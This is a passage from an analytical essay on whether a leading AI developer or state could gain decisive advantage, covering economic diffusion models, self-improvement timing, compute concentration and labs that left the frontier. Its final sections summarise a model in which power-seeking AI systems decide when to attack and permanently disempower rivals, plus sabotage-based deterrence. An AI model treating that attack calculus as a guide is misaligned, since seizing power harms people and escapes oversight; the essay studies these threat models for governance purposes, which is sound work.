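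Forethought's article describes American AI systems instructing workers in German factories, where the buildings, machines and staff are already in place. Both sides would gain, and American companies would compete for the business. But the robots these factories built would be in Germany and could build the next generation there. To outgrow the rest of the world, the US government would have to forbid many profitable sales and accept lower output for a time. Davidson thinks this would take an unusually coordinated effort, perhaps by a small group that had seized power, or by a bloc of democracies that extended today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian states.

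How fast others can copy the leader depends on how good their own AI is. If the leader's AI designs products 100 times faster than people could, human engineers who take one apart may need months to understand it, and by then it will be obsolete. If the engineers have AI nearly as good as the leader's, copying should speed up too. Diffusion therefore keeps small gaps small but does much less to narrow large ones, roughly as Bostrom suspected.

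AI may also let a follower skip steps. In a short forum post, Parker Whitfill imagines that OpenAI's GPT-6 trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A competitor could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and take the lead without having paid to train GPT-7 or GPT-8. Commenters replied that OpenAI could keep its best models for internal use, sell weaker or narrower ones, or limit how much outsiders can use them. One added that somebody might steal the weights. Keeping the best model private would cost the leader revenue, but could be worthwhile once the model does much of the leader's research.

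Tobias Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, worked out when diffusion is strong enough. His model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, with a technology gap between them and a deployment gap, meaning a difference in how widely they use AI. Left alone, each gap closes at its own rate. But wider use gives the leader experience that improves its AI, and better AI leads to wider use. When computing hardware is plentiful and progress in technology does not feed itself, the lead becomes self-reinforcing if

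β × ρ > λₓ × λ_z

where β is the rate at which deployment improves technology, ρ is the rate at which technology increases deployment, and λₓ and λ_z are the rates at which the technology gap and the deployment gap close by themselves.

Suppose the technology gap closes at 15 per cent a year and the deployment gap at 20 per cent. In the model, the lead grows without limit if βρ is greater than the product of these two rates, 0.03, and fades if βρ is smaller. The lead therefore fades if β and ρ are both 0.15, which makes βρ about 0.02, and grows if both are 0.2, which makes it 0.04. The lead can grow this way without any AI improving itself, so a leader could pull away in a slow takeoff even if technology leaked steadily to its rivals.

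Sytsma found that the follower's efforts to restore the balance work much better while the gap is small, and that leads from self-improving AI are generally harder to reverse than leads from deployment and investment. These findings describe possible patterns rather than forecasts, because hardly anyone knows the right parameter values. For instance, he let β take any value from 0 to 1. Each simulation also keeps the rates constant, whereas in a real takeoff copying and learning would probably both speed up, and the outcome would depend on which sped up more.

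### Could a company do the same?

Davidson thinks a single company is unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world but finds the idea surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might get one by automating its research before anyone else, then keep it by buying up compute, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals.

The company would then control nearly all of the world's best mental labour, but it would still need factories, machines and robots. Forethought's article puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that began with $1 trillion would have to double its capital nine times, to $512 trillion, to exceed that. If its monopoly lasted nine months after it acquired the first trillion, it would have to double its capital every month to pass the world total in that time.

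Davidson himself estimates that the doubling time soon after human-level AI would be about a year. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only about $1.7 trillion in nine months, and nine doublings would take nine years. He later added that the calculation should start after AI's fastest burst of software progress, when AI might be able to design much better robots, and he now considers monthly doubling more plausible than he did. The calculation still favors the company, because it assumes everyone else's capital stays at $400 trillion.

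A company has one advantage over a country in that it can decide centrally not to make sales that would help others catch up, whereas a government has to restrain thousands of firms. But a company's government would have strong security reasons to intervene before it built up industrial power on this scale. Christiano's distinction between nations and companies therefore holds up fairly well for economic growth. Kokotajlo's reply would matter more if the company used its AI to influence the government instead of trying to outgrow it.

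### The time each round of improvement takes

The hyperbolic equation assumes that growth is continuous, but AI improves in rounds, because people or AI systems have to design, train and test each new system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time* and shows that it determines whether a growth curve can become vertical.

A 1985 example from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff shows how. Suppose that AI does the research that makes computers faster, and runs on those computers itself. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI then works twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, within which the computers double in speed infinitely many times.

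Now suppose that no round can take less than three months. The first four doublings take 3.75 years, as before, and then there are four doublings a year. Progress would still be very fast, but a project three months ahead of its rival would be only one doubling ahead, and would stay twice as capable.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that capability can become infinite in a finite time only if it grows without limit and the generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough for their sum to be finite. If generation time has any minimum above zero, this cannot happen, however large each improvement is. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely, because some steps in AI research will always take time.

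The gap between laboratories can still become enormous. In the step-by-step version of the hyperbolic equation, each round adds the square of current capability. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. A leader one round ahead would at first be twice as capable as its rival, and four rounds later about 1,800 times as capable. The gap therefore depends on the size of each improvement as well as its timing. Ord considers it quite plausible that each round would raise capability by a fixed proportion, in which case a leader one round ahead would always be ahead by the same ratio.

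Self-improvement can turn a small lead into a very large one only if the time AI takes to double its own capability is much shorter than the time separating the leader from its nearest rival. Otherwise the rival begins its own self-improvement before the leader has completed more than a round or two. This follows from the formula for the capability gap, since the gap becomes large only when capability doubles many times during the lead.

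Davidson and colleagues divide self-improvement into three loops with different delays. Better software requires training a new model, which took about three months when they wrote in March 2025. Smaller improvements after the main training take much less time. Better chip designs take many months, because factories have to adopt them and make enough of the new chips. Producing more chips means building new factories, which takes years. All of these delays could shrink once AI does more of the work.

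On those figures, the leading laboratories are too close together for the condition to hold. Anthropic's one-week lead over OpenAI is a small fraction of the time one training run takes, and the American lead over China is only as long as one or two runs. The condition could still hold if laboratories found large improvements that need only days of further training, or if the leader's unreleased models were much further ahead than its public ones.

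Self-improvement might also slow down. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that the software loop alone would keep accelerating at about 50 per cent, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. The loop accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the output. They cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of mental effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If the true figure is below one, each doubling of capability takes longer than the last, and a fixed lead in time gives a smaller and smaller advantage in capability.

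They are more confident about the slower loops, giving a 75 per cent chance of acceleration if AI improves both software and chip designs, and about 90 per cent if it can also build chip factories. These loops would spread power more widely. An explosion in software alone would favour whoever owned the best algorithms and chips, most likely in the United States. One that needed better chips would also involve Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and one that needed many new factories would favour countries with a strong industrial base, such as China. So the self-improvement most likely to accelerate is also the hardest for a single laboratory to carry out alone. But leads in factories may last longer, since a rival cannot copy a chip plant as quickly as a training method.

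### How takeoff speed changes the gap

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a takeoff in four phases. In the first, capability grows exponentially at the pace of human researchers. In the second, growth speeds up as AI shortens the time between generations. The third begins when that time reaches its minimum, and growth settles into a faster exponential. In the fourth, growth slows as the systems approach some limit, which could be far below the best intelligence that physics allows.

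If a rival stayed exactly three months behind the leader, the gap in capability between them would change during the takeoff. If capability doubled every six months at first, the leader would be 1.4 times as capable as the rival. The ratio would rise during the second phase, reaching 8 if capability came to double every month, and stay there during the third. In the last phase the leader would slow down first, and the rival would nearly catch up if both faced the same limit. The leader's advantage would therefore be greatest in the middle of the takeoff, and it would last only if the leader used that time to gain something its rivals could not copy later, such as resources or political control.

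A slower takeoff makes the gap in the middle less extreme. Suppose capability doubles 20 times at an even pace. If this takes one year, a three-month lead equals five doublings, and the leader is 32 times as capable as its rival. If it takes four years, the same lead equals 1.25 doublings, and the leader is about 2.4 times as capable. If it takes ten years, the leader is 1.4 times as capable, about the same advantage that a three-month lead gives at today's pace. Slower takeoffs also leave more time for copying and for the lead to change hands. But they leave more time for Sytsma's feedback between deployment and technology too, which could help a leader that already had most of the customers.

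These figures assume an even pace. If half of the 20 doublings came in the last six months of a four-year takeoff, a three-month lead during that period would make the leader 32 times as capable, as in the one-year case. Competitors might not foresee this acceleration. Ord shows that observers cannot tell from growth over a limited period whether an explosion is under way. For example, monthly growth rates of 10, 20 and then 30 per cent are compatible with a curve that never turns vertical. He suggests that governments might require frontier laboratories to report their generation times. These reports would also help rivals and regulators judge whether a lead of a few weeks was still shorter than one round of improvement.

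## Does competition for computing power leave fewer laboratories?

Rival laboratories can use the same method, but they cannot use the same chip at the same time, so compute is one of the few things a leader might keep after its ideas spread. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic have been buying compute faster than the rest of the industry, so it is becoming concentrated in two laboratories, though not yet in one. Several smaller laboratories have already stopped competing at the frontier, mostly for lack of money.

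### A loop that can run either way

Better models bring in customers and investors. Their money buys compute, which lets a laboratory run more experiments, train larger models and serve more customers. A laboratory that starts ahead may therefore pull further ahead each time this cycle repeats.

Whether this happens depends on returns. Suppose that one laboratory has 1.5 times as much compute as another, and that each round of training, selling and buying raises this ratio to a fixed power. At a power of exactly 1 the ratio stays at 1.5. On either side of 1 the results soon diverge:

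| Rounds completed | Compute ratio at a power of 1.2 | Compute ratio at a power of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.38 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 12.3 | 1.04 |

The power is the product of three effects: how much extra compute improves the models, how much better models raise revenue, and how much compute the revenue buys. For the first effect, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

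Software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With the same labour, 1.5 times the compute yields only 1.2 times the progress. If spending on compute rises in step with revenue, the loop favours the leader only if each extra 1 per cent of progress raises revenue by more than 2.2 per cent. That is possible, since customers may pay far more for the best model than for the second best. Extra compute would also yield more progress if AI did much of the research, because the labour would then run on compute too. A laboratory with 1.5 times as much of both would make 1.5 times the progress.

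The two leaders' recent record doesn't look like a power above 1. Anthropic reportedly spent just over 40 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), yet it overtook OpenAI in model rankings and revenue. *An update on AI's most important number*, by Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), compares the companies' run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a year. Anthropic's rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by the end of July, when OpenAI's was roughly $40 billion. By late November, Parekh put them at $81 billion and about $70 billion, so OpenAI had closed much of the gap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, partly blames Anthropic's weaker third quarter on its models, which had lost some of their practical edge. Customers seem to follow the best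 model within months, which makes the loop fast but also lets it change direction.

### The case for concentration

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra found fierce competition in the market for large AI models. Developing a frontier model costs a great deal but serving one more user costs little, so a company with more customers has a lower development cost per customer. It can also use one general model for many different jobs. Korinek and Vipra thought these savings could concentrate the market later. They particularly worried that a modest advantage might feed on itself until one company had nearly all the customers, or that a company controlling one stage of production, such as cloud computing, might use it to favour its own business at the next.

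Their earlier *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) went further, arguing that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company can supply it more cheaply than several can. They expected intense competition among less capable models.

Anthropic's accounts fit the description of high fixed costs. According to its prospectus for a stock market listing, the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing future models in the first half of 2026 (Herrera and Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A rival with a tenth of the customers might still need a similar development budget to build equally good models.

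Scarcity adds to the leaders' advantage. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30 per cent in 2026, and suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic are the main cause. Memory chips are also scarce. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of available capacity (Android Authority, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*). Data centres also need power. OpenAI used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and it expects to need more than ten in 2027. A large nuclear reactor produces roughly one gigawatt. Laboratories that sign long contracts first get these inputs, and newcomers have to wait or pay more.

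In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, the computer scientist Wei Dai (2019) made a different argument about a later stage of takeoff. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) Larger companies have an advantage in many industries, but their growth is limited because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Employees have their own aims, so managers have to monitor them, bargain with them and guard against being misled. If all the workers were AI systems loyal to the chief executive, most of these costs would disappear and the company could grow much larger. Dai saw no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AI should not run the whole economy. Some countries might notice this, nationalise everything, put it under a single AI and outcompete countries that refused.

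*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) supports part of this with a formal model in which a company's preferred size depends on how well its members coordinate, not on how competent they are. More capable AI would not by itself produce larger companies. Dai's mechanism also needs AI workers that reliably share one person's aims. A laboratory that did not trust its systems would keep paying to monitor them, and might stay smaller than a rival that assumed they were loyal. Still, if several laboratories or countries had similar AI, each could reorganise in this way, so a single winner would need some other advantage.

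### Why several laboratories may survive

The best evidence of diminishing returns to computing power comes from China. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Any one of the largest American cloud companies owned more. Yet the best Chinese models have so far been only months behind. The comparison exaggerates how little computing power Chinese developers need, because they can also rent chips abroad and distil American models.

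Suppliers have reasons to keep several customers in business. Epoch AI notes that four or five buyers provide about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and a laboratory that bought most of the world's chips could dictate the price. Nvidia has invested in smaller cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, that compete with its largest customers. Amazon and Google each sell computing power to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

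Laboratories also have more than one source of money. When Anthropic filed for its listing in June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned that Anthropic's lead could be fleeting, particularly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI buildout. Google and Meta can pay for a laboratory out of their advertising profits for years, whether or not its models make money. Independent laboratories have not run short of money so far. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more frontier compute.

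Imitation limits what a leader can earn. Nicolas (2026) points out in *The moat is moot* that the price of a given level of capability falls about tenfold a year. At that rate, three months after a model appears, customers can buy the same capability for a little over half the price. The leader has little time to recover its development costs, and the follower can skip some of them. Nicolas nevertheless thinks the laboratories can profit by staying ahead rather than by defending any one model. If so, imitation protects small laboratories less than it seems to, because the profit goes to those that can afford the next model.

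A market with few laboratories need not behave like a monopoly. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses a standard economic model in which market power is inversely proportional to the number of equal competitors. Going from one company to three cuts market power by two-thirds, but going from ten to twenty-five changes little. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), a law review article, adds that the industry is highly innovative despite having few companies, and that the prospect of monopoly profits can encourage innovation. Both arguments are about prices and products, however, and three laboratories might be enough to keep subscriptions cheap but too few to limit one another's power, especially if two of them depended on the third for chips.

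### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Most frontier laboratories own little of the compute they use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Epoch AI expects the whole industry's spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion this year, almost 1 per cent of world output.

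Use is less concentrated than ownership. Epoch AI's tentative estimates for the end of 2025 count compute in units of Nvidia's H100 chip:

| Laboratory | Compute used, in H100 equivalents | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Rented |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Rented |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Mostly its own data centres |
| Google DeepMind | Probably just under 2 million | Google |
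| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Probably less than OpenAI | Meta, plus some rented |
| World total in operation | About 16 million | |

The five laboratories probably used less than half of the world total. Much of the rest went to smaller developers, to open-weight models and to other kinds of AI, such as systems that choose advertisements. A laboratory that wanted more compute could therefore still outbid someone outside the frontier.

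That reserve may not last. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 per cent of operating compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 per cent and quadrupled their compute each year while the world total tripled, they would have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and 80 per cent within five. Their spending is growing at roughly that pace. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's has grown about fourfold a year since 2023 and OpenAI's threefold. Josh You also reports, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

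Contracts for future compute are even more concentrated. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists $730 billion of signed commitments by OpenAI and $672 billion by Anthropic, followed by Microsoft with $71 billion. These figures overstate the concentration of computing power, because Google and Meta mostly build their own capacity and need fewer contracts. Still, the prospects look poor for a laboratory with neither a rich parent company nor contracts on this scale.

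The gap in computing power between the two leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, is closing. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had about 70 per cent of OpenAI's data-centre capacity, by OpenAI's internal estimate, and some forecasters expect each to have five to six gigawatts by the end of 2026. Once the two have most of the available compute, theirs can grow only about as fast as the total supply. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, which it considers feasible only if AI greatly accelerates the economy. In a slow takeoff lasting several years, the laboratories would probably reach this limit before the takeoff ended.

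### Renting from rivals

Anthropic's main suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three also compete with it, own part of it and use its models. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could put their own computing needs first, or use what they learn about its business to compete against it (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). OpenAI has been similarly dependent on Microsoft, which is also a shareholder. Close to half of OpenAI's reported $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

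A January 2025 staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission examined deals in which laboratories exchange shares for cloud computing. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* draws on that report to argue that these deals tie promising laboratories to the companies they might otherwise displace. However, Anthropic's strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), so they cannot outvote its founders on how much to spend on safety. They could still influence the company by delivering chips late or declining to renew a contract.

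SpaceX, which owns the laboratory xAI, agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, a competitor. Colossus 1 held more than half of the compute that xAI had at the two sites at the end of 2025. By October the deals were worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. SpaceX may have concluded that the chips would earn more from Anthropic's customers than from its own. A market for compute can concentrate it in this way without anyone buying a competitor. But the first contract, worth $1.25 billion a month, let either side leave with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. SpaceX is also still expanding Colossus 2, so it has not given up on its own models.

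To reduce the risk, Anthropic wrote software that moves its work between chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so that losing one supplier would hurt it less. Since September it has also been arranging its own data centres under a programme called Anthropic Direct, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years, though Google and Amazon are among the companies that may finance it.

### Laboratories that left the frontier

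Three well-funded start-ups stopped competing at the frontier in 2024. In each case, a large cloud company hired the start-up's leaders and licensed its technology instead of buying the business.

Inflection had plenty of compute for its size. It raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and planned a cluster of 22,000 H100s, which would have been among the largest in the world. In March 2024 it announced a model that it said came close to GPT-4 with 40 per cent of the training compute. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid the company about $650 million. Inflection's chatbot had several million monthly users but no obvious way to make money from them. Britain's competition authority reviewed the deal as a merger and cleared it, partly because it did not consider Inflection a strong competitor.

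Adept, which was building AI to operate ordinary office software, had raised about $415 million when Amazon hired its chief executive and several colleagues in June 2024. Adept said that if it had continued developing its own large models, fundraising would have taken up too much of its attention. Its problem was probably that it could not expect to keep paying for compute.

Character.AI made chatbots that play characters. In August 2024 Google rehired the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion, and Character.AI began to rely more on other developers' models. Caution had little to do with this, and if anything the company suffered from too little of it. The founders had left Google in 2021 after managers there declined to release their chatbot. Character.AI later faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors and announced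 its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

None of the three laboratories gave safety as its reason for leaving. All three left because they earned too little relative to the cost of the next model, which was also the main reason they lacked compute. Three cases are too few to rule out that caution hurts laboratories indirectly, for instance by delaying products that would have paid for more chips. But they do suggest that a laboratory can fail at the frontier without being especially careful, so if a cautious laboratory disappeared, that alone would not show that caution was to blame.

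A laboratory can remain a contender after a larger company buys it. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and with Google's chips the laboratory stayed at the frontier for much longer than it could probably have afforded alone. The number of contenders fell only in 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI laboratory, and stopped dividing its compute between them. xAI has likewise kept training models as part of SpaceX. But such laboratories lose the power to decide for themselves how fast to develop AI.

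### If investment collapses

The loop can also run backwards. About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of them can leave with little or no notice. But AIStockWire classes $442 billion of Anthropic's compute commitments as non-cancelable. A laboratory with such contracts that lost its customers would still have to pay for chips it no longer needed, and would have less money for the research that might win them back.

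Anthropic has $131 billion in cash, according to Mowshowitz. In the third quarter it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure. With no revenue, the cash would cover more than three years of spending at that rate, but only about 15 months if spending kept growing fourfold a year.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns that an AI bust could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, published by the Brookings Institution, compares the AI boom with that of the railways, which are a strong precedent. After the panic of 1893, lines with about a quarter of US railway mileage went into receivership, and by 1906 seven groups controlled roughly two-thirds of the network. In AI, the natural buyers would be the cloud companies, which already own the data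 centres and parts of the laboratories. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have each hired the leaders of a struggling start-up once before. But they would need to stay financially healthy through the bust themselves, and capital spending now consumes most of their operating profits.

In *What will an AI crash look like?*, Nandlall (2026) prefers a comparison with the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s. Investors lost heavily on those networks, but Nandlall thinks a similar AI crash could let electricity companies and infrastructure funds buy assets cheaply. These owners would have no models of their own to favour, so they might rent to any laboratory that could pay. The comparison is weaker for chips than for buildings and power lines, because fibre stays useful for decades while an AI chip is outdated within a few years. New laboratories would have to form quickly to benefit.

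They could start from open-weight models, which Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests could play the role that cheap leftover infrastructure played after earlier busts. Training better models would still take large clusters, and after a wave of takeovers the same few companies might own most of the clusters.

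## Could a leader disable its rivals before they can respond?

A leader that cannot outgrow its rivals might still try to stop them by force. Its success would depend on whether it could attack faster than they could prepare a defence. If so, a lead of a few days may be enough. Complete victory looks much harder among states with nuclear weapons, and the greater danger there is probably that a country attacks early because it expects to fall behind.

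### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modelled this contest in a draft paper. Their actors are AI systems that make their own plans and seek power, rather than companies or governments. The model has four parameters, each a length of time:

- *Takeoff time* runs from an AI's creation until it acts autonomously and can plan an attack or a defence.
- *Lag* is the time between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's.
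- *Attack time* is how long the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack.
- *Defence time* is how long the follower needs to plan and complete a defence.

An attack permanently disempowers any rival without a defence, and a completed defence stops every attack. The leader can strike once its takeoff time and attack time have passed. The follower is safe after the lag, its own takeoff time and its defence time. A single AI therefore wins if

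takeoff time + attack time < lag + takeoff time + defence time

Takeoff time is on both sides, so it cancels out:

attack time < lag + defence time

In this model, it makes no difference whether takeoff lasts a week or ten years, provided it takes equally long for both systems. If the times differ, the difference in effect adds to the follower's lag or reduces it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention one possible cause, an "alignment tax", in which safety constraints make a system slightly less capable. If safety work lengthened only the follower's takeoff by three months, its lag would in effect grow by three months, and if it lengthened only the leader's, the lead would shrink by the same amount.

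Takeoff speed could also matter indirectly, by changing the lag, the attack time and the defence time. If all three fell to a tenth of their length, the same side would win as before. But they would probably not fall equally, since AI might repair software in minutes and still need months to replace a damaged data centre.

The model also leaves out how capable each side is, so Bostrom's widening capability gap has no effect in it. The two philosophers acknowledge that this would change if a stronger attacker were more likely to succeed, and the shape of the takeoff would then matter again.

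They give two numerical cases, in which each time varies around an average. The units could be days:

| Average lag | Average attack time | Average defence time | Probability of a single winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | Nearly 1 |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | About 0.003 |

In the second case the lag is a quarter as long and an attack takes five times as long. With only one of these changes, the leader still wins almost every time, whether the lag is 15 and the attack time is 6 or the lag is 60 and the attack time is 30.

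A short lag therefore protects a follower only if attacks take longer than defences. In November 2026 OpenAI's public AI models were about a week behind Anthropic's. In the model, a follower with a week's lag is safe only if an attack takes at least a week longer than a defence. If defence takes longer than attack, the leader wins even with no lag.

### Whether to attack

So far the leader attacks whenever it can. In later versions of the model, it also weighs the possible outcomes. If V is the value of victory, F the value of a failed attack and N the value of not attacking, the leader should attack when its chance of success is greater than

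(N − F) / (V − F)

If a leader values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 60 and a failed attack at 0, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 60 per cent. If nobody would retaliate and failure were worth 50, the threshold would fall to 20 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that leaders would almost always attack unless failure carried a substantial penalty.

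Having more rivals makes an attack less attractive, because it fails if even one survives. A leader with a 90 per cent chance of disabling each of four rivals has a 66 per cent chance of disabling all of them, if the four outcomes are independent. Its chance would be higher if the rivals shared a weakness, such as the same cloud provider.

Uncertainty about who leads also favours defence. A follower's attack works only if its attack time plus its lag is shorter than the leader's defence time, so an AI that might be the follower has less reason to attack. Laboratories today are similarly uncertain because they cannot see one another's unreleased models. This is an argument for secrecy, but it assumes that rivals cannot bargain. If they could, knowing each other's strength might help them reach a settlement.

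### Would several winners be safer?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope for several winners. If each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values, a single winner gives humanity a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. With many winners, about a tenth of the systems would share those values, and people might keep some influence by forming coalitions, as small countries do.

The advantage of having many systems depends on their values varying independently. Rival laboratories use similar training methods, so a flaw in those methods could affect nearly all their systems. If all the systems shared human values, or none did, having many would not improve the odds.

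The two philosophers also concede that several powerful systems might fight for a long time and that people might become "civilian casualties". If lasting conflict were likely enough, gambling on a single winner could be safer. They are unsure whether to encourage more AI projects, which would shorten the lag between rivals but make it harder for humanity to decide not to build such systems at all.

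### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Whether a leader could disable its rivals by cyberattack may depend on how much both sides invest. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each find one at random. There is a 99 per cent chance that the defender has not fixed the flaw the attacker found. If both find all 100, the defender can fix them all and the attacker has no way in. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein take this idea from Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who argued that small investments favour attack but larger ones may come to favour defence.

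AI makes it easier to search for flaws, which could bring defenders closer to finding all of them. AI's cyber capabilities rose rapidly in 2026, but this does not settle whether attackers or defenders gain more. OpenAI's paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) still treats the effect on the balance between offence and defence as an open question.

Access to the best models probably matters more than the average effect. A frontier laboratory can check its systems with a model about as good as its closest rival's. An organisation that relies on open-weight models may have to defend itself with tools that are four to seven months behind. A leader may also have its newest model to itself for weeks before release, and could use that time to strengthen its own defences or look for weaknesses in others'. After finding a flaw, defenders must also install a repair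 without breaking the system.

A state trying to disable its rivals would also have to neutralise their nuclear weapons. James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts that AI could do this. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he points out that a threatened state could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, choose its moves at random and find ways to deliver weapons without missiles. The attacker would need thousands of steps to go right in an operation it could never test. Fearon therefore sees no reason for a panicked arms race or an early attack, and worries more that AI will help small groups obtain weapons of mass destruction.

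Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment largely agree. In an interview with Rodriguez, they describe three ways to prevent nuclear retaliation: destroying all of a rival's weapons at once, disabling its command networks, or building much better missile defences. Nearly succeeding is not enough, because a strike that destroyed 95 per cent of 400 warheads would leave 20, and a single surviving submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

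But Winter-Levy warns that there could be dangerous periods if AI advances faster than states adapt. A rival might not notice the danger if AI only improved the analysis of intelligence that the leader already collected. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI speeds up research on underwater sensors tenfold from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, before the United States had deployed the last of the twelve submarines it now plans. Some countermeasures, such as decoys, take much less time than a new submarine. Still, even a takeoff lasting several years, which would be slow for a software company, would leave a navy very little time to adapt.

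### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A state that fears a rival's AI project could threaten to sabotage it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, others disrupt the project before it succeeds. Every state expects this, which should deter them all from trying. The sabotage could escalate from covert interference and cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

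The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on stopping a project before it is complete. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists seven conditions for deterrence to work. In the case of AI they are roughly these:

1. A state cannot build the dangerous system without crossing some red line.
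2. Its rivals can detect the crossing.
3. They can explain clearly where the line is.
4. They are believably able to carry out their threat.
5. They are believably willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost is greater than the gain from going ahead.
7. The government they want to deter responds to costs and benefits.

Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as the red line. MIRI objects that this is very late, because little time may remain before the project produces a decisive advantage. AI's share of research also rises gradually, so there may be no clear moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections give months or years between automated research and superintelligence. They add that vague red lines can also deter, since no rival has brought down the US power grid with a cyberattack even though nobody knows exactly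 how the United States would respond. The comparison is weak because a blackout is a single visible event, while automation happens inside a laboratory.

Rivals also need to see what a laboratory is doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that stability requires each side to have enough visibility into the other's work and enough capacity to sabotage it, and that states could increase both. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the deterrence proposal assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility is dangerous in any AI race, and that threats could push states to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state must be able to detect violations before it can make threats conditional on them. Public rankings help little because they omit unreleased models, although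 a foreign intelligence service might know more.

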